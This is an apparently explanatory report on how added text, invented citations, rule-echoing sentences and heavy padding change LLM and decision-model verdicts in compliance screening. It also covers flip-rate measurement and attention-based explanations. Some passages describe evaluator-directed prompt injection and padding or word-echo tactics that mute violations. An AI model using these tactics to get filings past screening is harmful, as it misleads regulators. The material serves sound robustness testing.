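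These figures are hard to interpret. The groups contain different questions before and after the note was added, probably because the judge sorted the questions into types in the same reply as its verdict. Mistral's group of programming questions, for example, grew from 7,660 to 10,068. The drop for Qwen suggests that the note did some harm, but agreement with humans does not measure how many verdicts changed, or how many would have changed without the note.

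In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested the same note on models from the second half of the year. They used 439 pairs of answers and wrote the note about each assistant in turn. The table shows the share of verdicts, initially correct or not, that changed when the judge reread the same pair, when the researchers added the neutral note about a software engineer, and when they added the food note.

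| Judge | Plain repeat | Neutral note | Food note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5% | 9% | 10% |

The food note had no measurable effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and added only about one to three points to the repeat rate for the Claude and Qwen models. It added about seven points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also reacted more strongly to the food note than to the neutral one, either because of the content or because the food note is longer. GPT-4o, which is more than two years older, was about five points above its repeat rate, so most of the newer models were steadier.

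The eight decision models in the study behaved similarly, with an excess of one to six points. Lukassen and colleagues also cite an earlier test of one of them, Jev, in which adding two unrelated sentences around the question changed 4.6% of its decisions.

The repeat rates are higher here than for most of the safety judges, presumably because choosing the better of two answers is often a matter of taste. Three quarters of Claude Haiku 5.5's 12% is ordinary inconsistency, so that figure alone overstates the effect of the insertions.

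### Two experiments with much larger effects

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) tested Laya, a small model that reads a text and a multiple-choice question in a single pass and returns a probability for each option. The questions covered matters such as how urgent a message is or which hardware fault it describes. Each message was only about 20 to 60 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read), or roughly 15 to 45 words. The researchers surrounded the messages with office boilerplate about room bookings, badge rules and expense forms.

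Laya answered 79% of the questions correctly from the message alone. Its accuracy fell to 61% with 100 tokens of boilerplate and to 52% with either 300 or 800 tokens. The researchers had enlarged the model's context window for this test, so truncation did not cause the drop.

Accuracy is not a flip rate, but it sets a lower limit on one. If a model is right on a share a of the documents before the insertion and b afterwards, the verdicts that stayed correct can make up at most b. The flip rate is therefore at least

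F ≥ 1 − b/a.

For Laya, this is 1 − 52/79, or 34%. The true rate is higher if the boilerplate also turned some wrong answers into right ones.

Laya's answers seem to have depended more on the boilerplate than on the message. When Khan and T removed the message and left only the boilerplate, Laya gave the same answer to the sentiment question 91% of the time. It may judge the document as a whole, so that a mostly unremarkable document gets an unremarkable label, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, the proportion of irrelevant text matters more than the amount. An extra paragraph hardly changes that proportion in a 200-page prospectus. It could matter more in a system with retrieval, where the model receives only a few short chunks and the relevant sentence may already share its chunk with boilerplate.

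Adding 800 tokens of unrelated encyclopedia sentences reduced accuracy to 57%, a slightly smaller drop than office boilerplate caused. Messages from the other tasks, which looked like real evidence but were irrelevant to the question, reduced it further, to 42%.

Extra training helped against some kinds of added text but not others. Khan and T trained one version of Laya on documents that included long stretches of office boilerplate, and its accuracy fell only from 94% to 76% when they added 800 tokens of similar text. It scored 80% with encyclopedia sentences, which were not in its training data, but 44% with messages from other tasks, almost as low as the original model. Another version, trained only on short texts, scored 95% without added text but 55% with boilerplate, so a high score on clean documents does not show that a model is robust. However, all the test documents were synthetic,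 and Laya is far smaller than the LLMs in most screening systems.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) added a short, mildly emotional story, for example about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before asking models to choose between two actions or judge somebody's behaviour. On dilemmas with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered the average probability of the right action by up to 30 percentage points, with the largest drop for Llama 3.2 3B.

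Much of this effect came from adding a story, whatever its emotional content. Compared with emotionally neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most nine points. In a second test, where models rated everyday behaviour as good, acceptable or wrong, the emotional content itself strongly affected Gemma 3 4B. Unpleasant stories raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with neutral stories.

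These are changes in probability, and only some of them would change the answer. The right action is still the most likely one after a drop from 95% to 65%, but not after a drop from 70% to 40%. Three of the four models were also very small, with three to four billion parameters, and the effects were consistently smaller on the fourth, GPT-4.1.

The stories' irrelevance is also debatable. In the dilemmas, the story and the choice were both about "you", linked by the word "later". In one case, Qwen3 4B wrote in its reasoning that the earlier experience might have put the person in a bad mood, which is reasonable if the question is what someone would probably do. The researchers had removed stories that could excuse bad behaviour, but they acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective. Irrelevance is usually clearer with compliance rules, because the canteen menu can't change the number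 of days in Marlow's plan.

### Claims and citations

Claim-adding text changes more verdicts than neutral text. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, it flipped 6.2% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard 4, the two most sensitive judges. That was about three times as many as plain comments flipped, but claim-adding text made no difference on the most robust judge. In the earlier test that Lukassen and colleagues cite, an observer's opinion changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions, while the two unrelated sentences changed 4.6%.

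Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer. With this sentence, the share of verdicts that changed was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than in a repeat without it for the five LLM judges from 2026, and 3 to 27 points higher for the eight decision models. Claiming a 90% majority influenced every decision model more than claiming a 60% majority.

Citations had the largest effect of all these insertions. The researchers added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to the better answer, without changing its wording. This changed 32 to 40% of the verdicts of the 2026 LLM judges, compared with 2 to 9% when the test was repeated with no insertion. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which was unaffected by the food note, changed 32% of its verdicts.

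A citation seems to have counted against an answer, at least with the decision models. The typical decision model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41% when the better answer had a citation, and rose to 81% when the worse answer had one. This may have been partly reasonable, since the citations were invented and some were implausible. But filings are full of references to laws, standards and auditors, so a tester can't assume that such a reference has no effect or always helps the filer.

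Text that gives the judge instructions is a form of prompt injection, but its effects also show how much models differ. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested 14 decision models and found that a note addressed to the evaluator reversed between 0% and 49% of correct verdicts, depending on the model.

### Words that echo the question

An insertion that makes no claim about the filer's compliance can still mislead a model by repeating the words of the rule. Suppose Marlow's plan also included the sentence "New staff must complete training on serious security incidents within 15 days." This sentence repeats the rule's subject and deadline but doesn't mention reporting to the regulator. A model that relies on matching words might take it as evidence of compliance.

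The best evidence for this effect comes from search engines, where LLMs label how relevant a passage is to a query. Tamber and Lin (2025) found in *Illusions of Relevance* that adding a query's words to an unrelated passage could earn it a perfect relevance score. A comparable failure in compliance screening would be passing a filing because it mentions the right subject.

They also inserted unrelated sentences into relevant passages, which could still get perfect scores. This is a failure for a search engine, because the unrelated sentences reach the top of the results, but it would be the right behaviour for a screening model, since irrelevant text shouldn't change the verdict. High "attack success" in this kind of study therefore doesn't always mean a high flip rate.

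In 2024, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues documented the echo effect in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. They put query words into random and irrelevant passages, and the added words strongly influenced the labels given by the models of the time. Some of those models agreed with human labels about as often as people agree with each other, so the weakness didn't show in the overall score. The models were also more likely than people to call a passage relevant, which made their "not relevant" labels more trustworthy than their "relevant" ones. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are at least two years old, but the method would be easy to adapt. A tester could build a sentence from the words of each rule, add it to non-compliant filings, and check whether they start to pass.

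### Position and model

Laya did worst when the irrelevant text came before the evidence. In 1,800-token documents, Khan and T measured about 60% accuracy with the evidence at the very start and 38% with only 100 tokens of boilerplate before it. In shorter documents with 800 tokens of boilerplate, accuracy was 62% with the evidence first, 51% with it last and 42% with it in the middle.

Text after the evidence reduced accuracy less, but Laya still scored only 62%, compared with 79% on the message alone. With the evidence 100 tokens from the start, lengthening the document from 400 to 2,000 tokens by adding text at the end did not reduce accuracy further.

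Results for LLM safety judges suggest a similar pattern. A moral remark added after a harmful reply flipped none of their correct verdicts, while a disclaimer placed before the reply flipped up to 2.8%. But the two texts also differ in wording, so position may not explain the difference. To isolate the effect of position, a tester would have to insert the same paragraph at the beginning, middle and end of each filing.

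Small models are often more sensitive, but size does not reliably predict sensitivity. Shaw and colleagues found only a weak tendency for larger models to be steadier, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was more sensitive than smaller ones. Tamber and Lin also examined model size, position, and the balance between relevant and irrelevant content, and describe many of their results as counterintuitive.

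Being built as a guard model does not guarantee robustness either. Of the two guard models that Zhou and colleagues tested, one was among the most sensitive judges and the other was the least sensitive. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate also depended on its prompt. A regulator therefore needs to test the complete system it plans to use, including the prompt, and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

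### Close calls

An insertion is most likely to change a verdict that the model was unsure of. Suppose a model assigns probability p to "non-compliant" and chooses this verdict whenever p is above 0.5. Its margin can be written as the log-odds,

m = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is zero at p = 0.5 and grows as the model becomes more confident. If an insertion lowers the log-odds by d, the verdict flips when d is larger than m.

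An insertion can lower every filing's margin by the same amount and still flip only the borderline verdicts. With d = 1, a filing that starts at p = 0.6 has a margin of about 0.4, so its probability drops to 0.36 and the verdict flips. A filing that starts at p = 0.9 has a margin of about 2.2, so its probability drops only to 0.77 and the verdict stays the same.

Lukassen and colleagues could read the decision models' probabilities directly. Across most of their tests combined, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The odds of a flip roughly halved with each 0.1 increase in probability. However, citations on the better answer and rewrites in an emotional tone flipped even confident verdicts. High confidence therefore offers some protection, but only against weak distractions.

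The LLM judges in the study returned no probabilities, so the same analysis isn't possible for them. They tended to flip on the same pairs of answers as the decision models, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. This suggests that the verdicts on some documents are easy to change whichever model is used.

Margins, or how close the cases were, also help explain why some flip rates were low and others high. In the safety test, most judges labelled nearly all the harmful replies correctly, so few cases were close. The pairs of answers included many close calls and had higher repeat rates. Laya's verdicts were uncertain even before the researchers added much text, and the boilerplate outweighed the evidence. The moral dilemma test used small models and stories that could be seen as relevant.

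An insertion probably won't flip the verdict on Marlow's plan, because 30 days clearly exceeds 15 and a capable model should have a wide margin. But suppose the rule required reporting "without undue delay" and the plan promised it "once the facts are established". Reasonable examiners could disagree, the model's margin would be small, and the canteen paragraph might be enough to change the verdict. A regulator that tests only clear-cut filings will therefore underestimate the flip rate for borderline ones. It should test both kinds and report their flip rates separately.

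## What happens when a filing is padded to great length?

Padding, or irrelevant text inserted in bulk, can make a model give less weight to a violation even when it can still find and quote it. In an August 2026 experiment, a paragraph about a financial risk raised one model's probability of recommending "sell" by 3.2 percentage points in a 2,000-token document (about 1,500 words). At 32,000 tokens, the paragraph had no more effect than an irrelevant one, although the model could still report its contents. The effect shrank less in stronger models, and padding often does no harm on simple look-up questions. None of the experiments measured compliance verdicts. The closest tested investment judgments on company filings, and the others used exam questions, arithmetic, coding and similar tasks.

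### Retrieving a passage and being influenced by it

A model can retrieve a passage if it correctly reports the contents when asked. The passage has influence if the model's verdict or score depends on its presence. Suppose somebody adds 300 pages of unrelated policies to Marlow's plan. The model may still correctly answer "within 30 days" when asked how soon Marlow reports serious incidents, so it can retrieve that promise. To measure the promise's influence, a tester would replace it with neutral text of the same length and see how far the probability of "non-compliant" falls. If it hardly falls, the promise had little influence on the verdict.

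Liu and Liu (2026) measured both in *Reading Is Not Using*. They took the annual reports of twelve US companies and wrote one risk paragraph for each, such as a legal settlement of a stated amount or a loan covenant the company was close to breaching. Each paragraph contained checkable figures and had to fit the rest of the report, so the researchers discarded any risk that would have required changes elsewhere.

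They condensed each company's material into a short filing and made six versions of it, one with the risk paragraph and five with neutral paragraphs of the same length. The influence of the risk paragraph at length ℓ is

Use(ℓ) = S(T, ℓ) − [S(N₁, ℓ) + S(N₂, ℓ) + … + S(N₅, ℓ)] / 5,

where S is the model's score, T is the version with the risk and N₁ to N₅ are the neutral versions. Averaging over five versions matters because the wording of any single replacement also moves the score a little.

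The researchers then lengthened all six versions to 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens by adding accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company or the risk. They placed this text either all before or all after the short filing. The information about the company stayed the same, so a careful reader would give the risk the same weight at every length.

For models with downloadable weights, the score was the probability of "sell" when the model had to choose between buying, holding and selling. Liu and Liu's main model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, is a base model, meaning it has not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Few companies would use it for screening, but Liu and Liu chose it because one of their tools for looking inside a model existed only for base models. For commercial models, whose probabilities they could not read, they asked for an estimate of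 the company's chance of defaulting within twelve months.

To find the noise floor, they inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company in the same way and measured how far these moved the score. They tested retrieval separately by asking the model what the filing said about the matter and checking its answer against a key.

### From 2,000 to 128,000 tokens

The table shows the influence of the risk paragraph, in percentage points, when the padding comes before the short filing. The figures for qwen3.8-max, a commercial model, are changes in the estimated chance of default and cannot be compared with the other models' figures.

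| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| qwen3.8-max (chance of default) | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.1 |

For the main model, the risk paragraph still had a detectable effect on the score at 8,000 tokens when the padding came after the filing (p = 0.04), but not when the padding came before it. At 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the risk paragraph moved the score no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. Yet the model answered the retrieval question correctly for all twelve companies at every length, and it never reported the risk in a version that did not contain it.

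The wording of the investment question does not explain the decline. When Liu and Liu asked instead whether a credit-rating downgrade was likely, with the padding placed after the filing, the influence still fell from 4.9 points at 2,000 tokens to 0.6 points at 128,000.

They also wrote seven versions of each risk, from almost harmless to close to default. At 2,000 tokens, the main model's average probability of "sell" was 23 points higher for the most severe version than for the mildest. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was only 4 points. The model still put 79% of pairs of risks in the right order of severity, compared with 93% in the short documents and 50% for guessing. A screening model that behaved like this might rank a serious violation above a minor one but give them almost the same score.

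Part of this compression could come from the probability scale. Subtracting the neutral average removes any general shift towards optimism or pessimism, but the same evidence still moves a probability less when it is already near 0 or 100%. For example, an increase of 0.13 in the log-odds raises 50% to 53.2%, but 5% to only 5.7%. The padding did make the models' answers somewhat more optimistic, which would push the probability of "sell" towards 0. However, Liu and Liu describe this shift as modest, so it is unlikely to explain a fall from 3.2 points to almost nothing. It would not explain the poorer ranking either, because a change of scale does not alter the order.

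### Stronger models

The influence faded less in larger models. Qwen3.5-27B was the only downloadable model for which it stayed clearly above zero at every length with the padding on either side. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B still responded about as strongly as the main model did at 2,000. But its response had fallen by two thirds, and most of that drop had occurred by 8,000 tokens, which is short for a filing.

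The evidence on qwen3.8-max is weaker than the headline result suggests. Its response roughly halved, and at 128,000 tokens it was no longer distinguishable from the response to irrelevant paragraphs (p = 0.11). However, with only twelve companies, the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.20). The model also kept 88% of its range on the severity test, whereas the main model kept less than a fifth. Padding may have somewhat weakened the model's response to the risk, but this experiment can't establish that.

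Two other models had further problems. The risk shifted the response of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap commercial model run at its lowest reasoning setting, by 16.5 points at 2,000 tokens but only 2.9 at 128,000. The model also began to miss the passage, retrieving it for only seven of the twelve companies. The results for the assistant version of Qwen3.5-9B were stranger. When the padding came first, the risk made the model less likely to recommend selling from 8,000 tokens onwards, but when the padding came last, the risk made it more likely to do so at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this. They tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is unknown whether padding weakens the risk's influence on the strongest models of late 2026 in the same way.

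### Complete annual reports

The short filings with added text are artificial, so Liu and Liu also used complete 10-Ks, the annual reports that US companies file with the securities regulator. They first inserted the twelve risk paragraphs into these reports and removed any passages that contradicted the inserted text. The model's answers to the retrieval question covered 93% of the facts, but the paragraphs barely changed its recommendation (−0.4 points).

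The researchers then turned to risks that companies had disclosed themselves. They chose twenty 10-Ks filed between February and August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and replaced one real disclosure in each with neutral text. Because companies often repeat information, they also deleted every other passage that gave the same figures.

In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the real disclosures raised Qwen3.5-27B's probability of "sell" by an average of 3.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.9, which narrowly includes zero). The average was 4.2 points (0.3 to 8.9) for the 16 disclosures that were clearly bad news. In the complete reports, the effect was 0.0 points (−0.3 to 0.3), although the model retrieved all twenty disclosures. The smaller main model did not respond to the real disclosures even in the excerpts, so there was no effect for greater length to reduce.

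This test is more realistic, but it does not isolate padding. The rest of a 10-K contains information about the same company, such as cash reserves that make a settlement affordable, and a good analyst would take it into account. For Qwen3.5-27B, 3.4 points of influence had remained in 128,000 tokens of mostly unrelated text, so the zero in the real reports may be due as much to their content as to their length. This explanation is less plausible for a fixed compliance rule, because nothing in Marlow's accounts could make 30 days acceptable under a 15-day rule.

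### Does length alone do harm?

In an earlier study, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of length from that of distraction. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted filler between the information and the question. They also had the models recite the original problem, and counted only word-for-word recitations as correct.

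With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24%. On a simpler task, adding three numbers from a list of 50, its accuracy fell by 59 points within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by 8 points.

Du and colleagues next replaced the essays with blank spaces, and then with masked tokens, which the models could not attend to. Llama and a second small model, Mistral 7B, still did worse. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy was at least 7.9 points lower on every task. Moving the information next to the question did not prevent the losses in the blank-space test.

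Larger models often handled the padding well. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the addition task. GPT-4o lost only one point on the general-knowledge questions. On the arithmetic problems, Gemini improved by six to nine points, while GPT-4o lost about seven. The researchers did not test whether these larger models could still recite the problems, so their results are weaker evidence about the gap between retrieval and use. All the models in this study are at least two generations old.

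*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026; a different researcher from the two above) disputes that blank spaces and masking are fair tests of length. Liu hid a four-digit code in a long text and asked small models for it. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time. When the same filler was masked, accuracy dropped to about 50%, probably because masking leaves large gaps between word positions that do not occur in training.

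Blank spaces lowered accuracy much more than neutral text did. The same small model answered 59.1% of general-knowledge questions without filler and 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, but only 36.0% with blank spaces. Du and colleagues may therefore have measured the effect of odd input as well as length. That concern doesn't apply to their tests with essays, and Liu did not test visible text beyond 4,000 tokens on the general-knowledge questions, so ordinary padding could still impair reasoning at greater lengths.

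The code search did break down when another sentence gave a different code for the same item. Accuracy fell to between 11 and 21% in long texts full of sentences in the same format, some of which contradicted the right answer. Those contradictions are not irrelevant text, because a reader who finds two codes for the same item can't know which is correct. In short documents, similar sentences about other items did little damage. Every long document contained at least one contradiction, so the effect of similar but harmless sentences at that length remains unmeasured.

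These results suggest that padding matters more when the model has to reason about the evidence than when it only has to find it. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) supports this. Added irrelevant text clearly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where answers combine facts from more than one passage, but had little effect on SQuAD, where one passage is enough. Applying a rule with a fixed deadline resembles answering a SQuAD question, while applying a rule that covers only certain companies, with exceptions in an appendix, is closer to HotpotQA.

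A model whose output is limited to a few labels can still do worse on long documents. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that the decision model Jev answered one set of long-document questions with 93.5% accuracy for texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% for texts of around 20,000. The longer texts were naturally long rather than padded and came with different questions, so they may also have been harder. In a second test, which recorded where the supporting sentence appeared in each text, Jev and two large language models did worst when that sentence was near the middle.

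Some decision models fail more visibly. Subramanian found that two models with a 32,000-token limit rejected most of the test items at or above that length. A filer who padded a document past such a limit would get no verdict, which would at least alert the screening team.

### Legal questions between blocks of scenery

The test closest to legal screening used much less padding. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) put a block of sentences about beautiful scenery before and after each of 100 multiple-choice law exam questions. Each block had 10 or 30 sentences, so the longer version added 60 sentences to a question, perhaps a thousand words. In another version, they put two scenery sentences between every sentence of the question and between the answer choices. The filler contained no numbers, instructions or legal terms.

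The three models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, generally did worse with the filler. Their ranking also shifted, and the same change sometimes improved one model's results and worsened another's.

The results are only a first indication, as Lou and Shin acknowledge. With 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, although comparing the same questions with and without filler is more precise. Lou and Shin report no repeat runs, so some of the changes may be random. They also removed all line breaks from the padded questions, which could have made the answer choices harder to tell apart even without the filler. All three models are small and more than a year old.

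### How a passage loses its influence

Language models move information between different parts of a text mainly through attention. An attention head is a small component that gives every earlier token a weight and draws in information in proportion to those weights. If the passage that matters has the score s* and the other tokens have the scores sⱼ, the share of attention on the passage is

a* = exp(s*) / [exp(s*) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)].

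Every additional token enlarges the softmax denominator, which reduces the relevant passage's share of attention. Suppose the passage contributes exp(s*) = 50 and each irrelevant token contributes 0.01. With 2,000 irrelevant tokens, the passage receives 50/70, or 71%, of the attention, but with 128,000 it receives 50/1,330, or about 4%. If the model gives irrelevant tokens much lower scores, even large numbers of them reduce this share only slightly, but a few irrelevant tokens with high scores can reduce it a lot.

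Liu tested this idea on five models with up to three billion parameters. The attention left on the hidden code explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the models' losses, compared with 2 to 8% for text length. This is a correlation, because the experiment never changed the attention directly.

Liu and Liu looked for where inside the model the risk paragraph lost its effect, using two tools that identify words and concepts in a model's internal activity. Both tools detected the risk at the paragraph's position about as clearly in documents of 128,000 tokens as in documents of 2,000, so the model had processed the passage normally. Neither tool detected the specific risk at the position where the model produces its recommendation, even in short documents where the risk clearly affected the answer. These observations are also correlational. They suggest that the model retrieves the information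 from elsewhere when it produces its recommendation, and that the long document interferes with this retrieval.

The main model has two channels for this. Some of its layers use attention to look back at the original text. The others keep a running summary of fixed size, which they update with every token, so that more text has to share the same space. Liu and Liu intervened in each channel, which provides causal evidence:

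- They processed a document with the risk paragraph and a neutral version up to the end of that paragraph, and then exchanged the running summaries. With the summary from the neutral version, the risk lost about 65% of its influence, although its text was still available to attention. With the summary from the risk version, 44% of the influence appeared in a document that didn't contain the risk.
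- They blocked all attention to the risk paragraph. This removed 44 to 48% of its influence, after subtracting the effect of the same block on a neutral paragraph. Blocking only the few heads that attended to it most made no measurable difference.

The percentages don't have to add up to 100, because the two channels feed into each other. Both clearly carry information about the risk to the decision, but the researchers made these interventions in 2,000-token documents. The evidence that length weakens the channels is less direct. One of the heads that responded most to the risk gave it 1.5% of its attention in the short documents and 0.06% at 128,000 tokens. Liu and Liu copied the output of such heads from a short document into a long one, but this did not restore the lost influence, because the score for "sell" rose by almost the same amount whether or not the short document contained the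 risk.

In documents of 8,000 tokens, the risk paragraph had the same influence whether it was 1,000 or 5,500 tokens away from the question. When it stayed 1,000 tokens away but the document was lengthened to 32,000 tokens, the paragraph's influence fell by 0.8 points (p = 0.03). The total amount of text seems to matter more than the distance, which fits the idea of a running summary with limited space.

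All the successful interventions were on one base model with this mixed design. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has no running summary, the researchers could confirm only that attention to the risk drops sharply in long documents. Blocking attention in Llama gave no clear result because the risk already had little influence on the model.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the irrelevant text itself by giving five base models prompts such as "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is". The first sentence offers no other capital, but it still lowered the model's score for "Berlin". The researchers looked for attention heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence while contributing less to the right answer, and called them intrusion heads.

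Part of what these heads add comes from the irrelevant text and promotes words related to it, such as "computers". However, support for "Berlin" falls mainly because the heads draw less from the question itself. This breakdown describes what each part contributes but does not prove that it causes the wrong answer. Stronger evidence comes from an intervention on four tasks, including arithmetic problems and medical questions with irrelevant material added. Preventing about ten heads from attending to the added context and other supporting text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average.

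The intrusion heads were largely different from the heads that retrieve useful evidence, which could explain how a model can quote a passage correctly while irrelevant text still affects its answer. But Kukreja and colleagues identified the heads in base models with at most eight billion parameters, using irrelevant passages of only about 12 or 100 tokens, so their account applies more directly to short insertions than to hundreds of pages of padding.

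### From a muted passage to a missed violation

Whether a loss of influence changes the verdict depends on what the model would answer without the passage. Let b be the log-odds of "non-compliant" when the violating passage is absent, k the amount the passage adds in a short document, and w the share of its influence that remains after padding. The log-odds are then

L = b + wk,

and the model flags the filing if L is above zero. Suppose b is −1.5, because the rest of Marlow's plan looks sound, and the 30-day promise adds 4. In the short plan L is 2.5, which corresponds to a 92% probability of "non-compliant". If padding leaves half of the influence, L is 0.5 and the model still flags the plan, with a probability of 62%. If only an eighth remains, L is −1 and the plan passes. The numbers are invented, and padding may also change b, but they show how a model can lose much of its response with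 no visible effect and then miss the violation.

The same loss can also cause false flags. If Marlow had promised to report within ten days, a system that treats missing evidence as non-compliance, as Roman and colleagues' does, might flag the padded plan.

The risk is probably greatest when the question is broad. Neither "Should an investor sell?" nor a request to grade a company's overall compliance indicates which paragraph matters. A question about the reporting deadline is more like the retrieval test, which the main model passed at every length. Liu and Liu found that restating the relevant facts just before the decision restored much of the lost influence. A screening prompt that names a single rule may have some of the same benefit, but they did not test one.

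A correct quotation is therefore weak evidence that the quoted passage affected the verdict. If the model marks a padded version of Marlow's plan "compliant", it may still be able to cite the 30-day promise when a reviewer asks about it. To find out whether padding has reduced the violation's effect on the score, the tester has to replace the promise with neutral text in both the short and the padded plan, and compare how much the score changes in each.

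## Can a verdict that never flips still be wrong?

A model that answers "compliant" to every filing never changes its verdict, whatever text is added, and it misses every violation. A good screening model therefore needs a low flip rate, but it must also change its verdict when a relevant part of the document or the rule changes. In an October 2026 study, researchers deleted, swapped or negated the rule given to five older models, and only 1.3 to 9.4% of the compliance verdicts changed, partly because many of the cases were easy to decide without the rule. In another test, newer models responded much more strongly to a changed rule.

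### Taking the rule away

Rule sensitivity is how often the verdict changes when a tester deletes, replaces or reverses the rule but does not change the document. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) measured it on a task close to document screening. Each model read a rule and a short description of what a company or person had done, then answered "compliant" or "non-compliant". The cases, about half of them violations, came from 20 areas of law and platform policy, including data protection, money laundering and discrimination in education.

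The researchers kept the case the same and either deleted the rule, replaced it with one from a different area, or negated it by changing "must" to "must not". The table shows how many verdicts changed, and how accurate the models were with the original rule and with no rule. All five models date from 2024.

| Model | Changed: rule deleted | Changed: rule swapped | Changed: rule negated | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy without rule |
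|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

Llama Guard 3 had the most stable verdicts and by far the worst accuracy. The researchers adapted this guard model by putting the rule where its built-in safety categories normally go. It labeled 98.5% of the cases "compliant", so it missed nearly all the violations. Even two unrelated sets of verdicts this lopsided would differ on only 1.9% of cases.

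The four general models were right about 90% of the time, and almost as often without the rule. The case descriptions evidently give away most of the answers. In an earlier audit of the same collection, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) removed the field that stated each case's outcome. A program that only counted words, without using the rule, still separated violations from compliant cases with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A description of a firm that ignored its customers' complaints for a year sounds like a violation under almost any rule. Marlow's plan is different, because a reader can't judge "30 days" without knowing the deadline.

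Sadhu and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the models ignore rules. Also, not every altered rule calls for a new verdict. For example, a compliant data-protection case would usually remain compliant under an unrelated rule about payments. Negating a rule should reverse more verdicts, but the prompt contained only the first 300 characters of each rule, so the part that decided the case may have been missing.

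To find cases where the rule mattered, the researchers selected those that a model judged correctly with the rule but wrongly without it. Each general model had 94 to 187 such cases out of about 3,950. An unrelated rule changed 73 to 78% of the verdicts on these cases, compared with 8 to 12% overall. The researchers see this as evidence that models respond to the rule when the outcome depends on it.

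This control is weaker than it looks because the cases were selected for verdicts that changed when the rule was removed, and an unrelated rule is hardly more useful than no rule. Negating the rule is a more informative test, and it changed only 33 to 52% of the verdicts, even though these were the cases where the rule mattered most. However, only 31 to 53 cases per model contained a "must" or "shall" to negate.

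Rule sensitivity also depends on the task. On ContractNLI, where the model compares a contract excerpt with a statement about it, Llama-3.3-70B changed 32% of its verdicts and was right 79% of the time. On LegalBench questions about tax law and privacy policies, it changed 26%, but it was no more accurate than guessing, so some of those changes may reflect an inability to do the task rather than sensitivity to the rule. Contract excerpts resemble filings more than the short case descriptions do, so rule sensitivity in real document screening may be higher than the main results suggest.

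### Cases that only the rule can decide

In their earlier audit, Sadhu and colleagues built a test that models can't pass without using the rule. They wrote 200 groups of two rules and two cases, where one case satisfies only the first rule and the other satisfies only the second. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90. A company that deletes them after 30 days satisfies only the first rule, while one that waits 400 days satisfies only the second. A model that ignores either the rule or the case can't judge all four combinations correctly. Random guessing would get all four right in one group out of 16.

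Three guard models got at most 1% of the groups completely right. A general model with eight billion parameters got none right when it had to answer immediately, but about 74% when it could reason step by step first. The 74% comes from one prompt and only 40 groups (95% confidence interval 59 to 85%). Even so, it suggests that the low rule sensitivity in *Verdict Without the Rule* may also be partly due to its standard prompt, which required a one-word answer.

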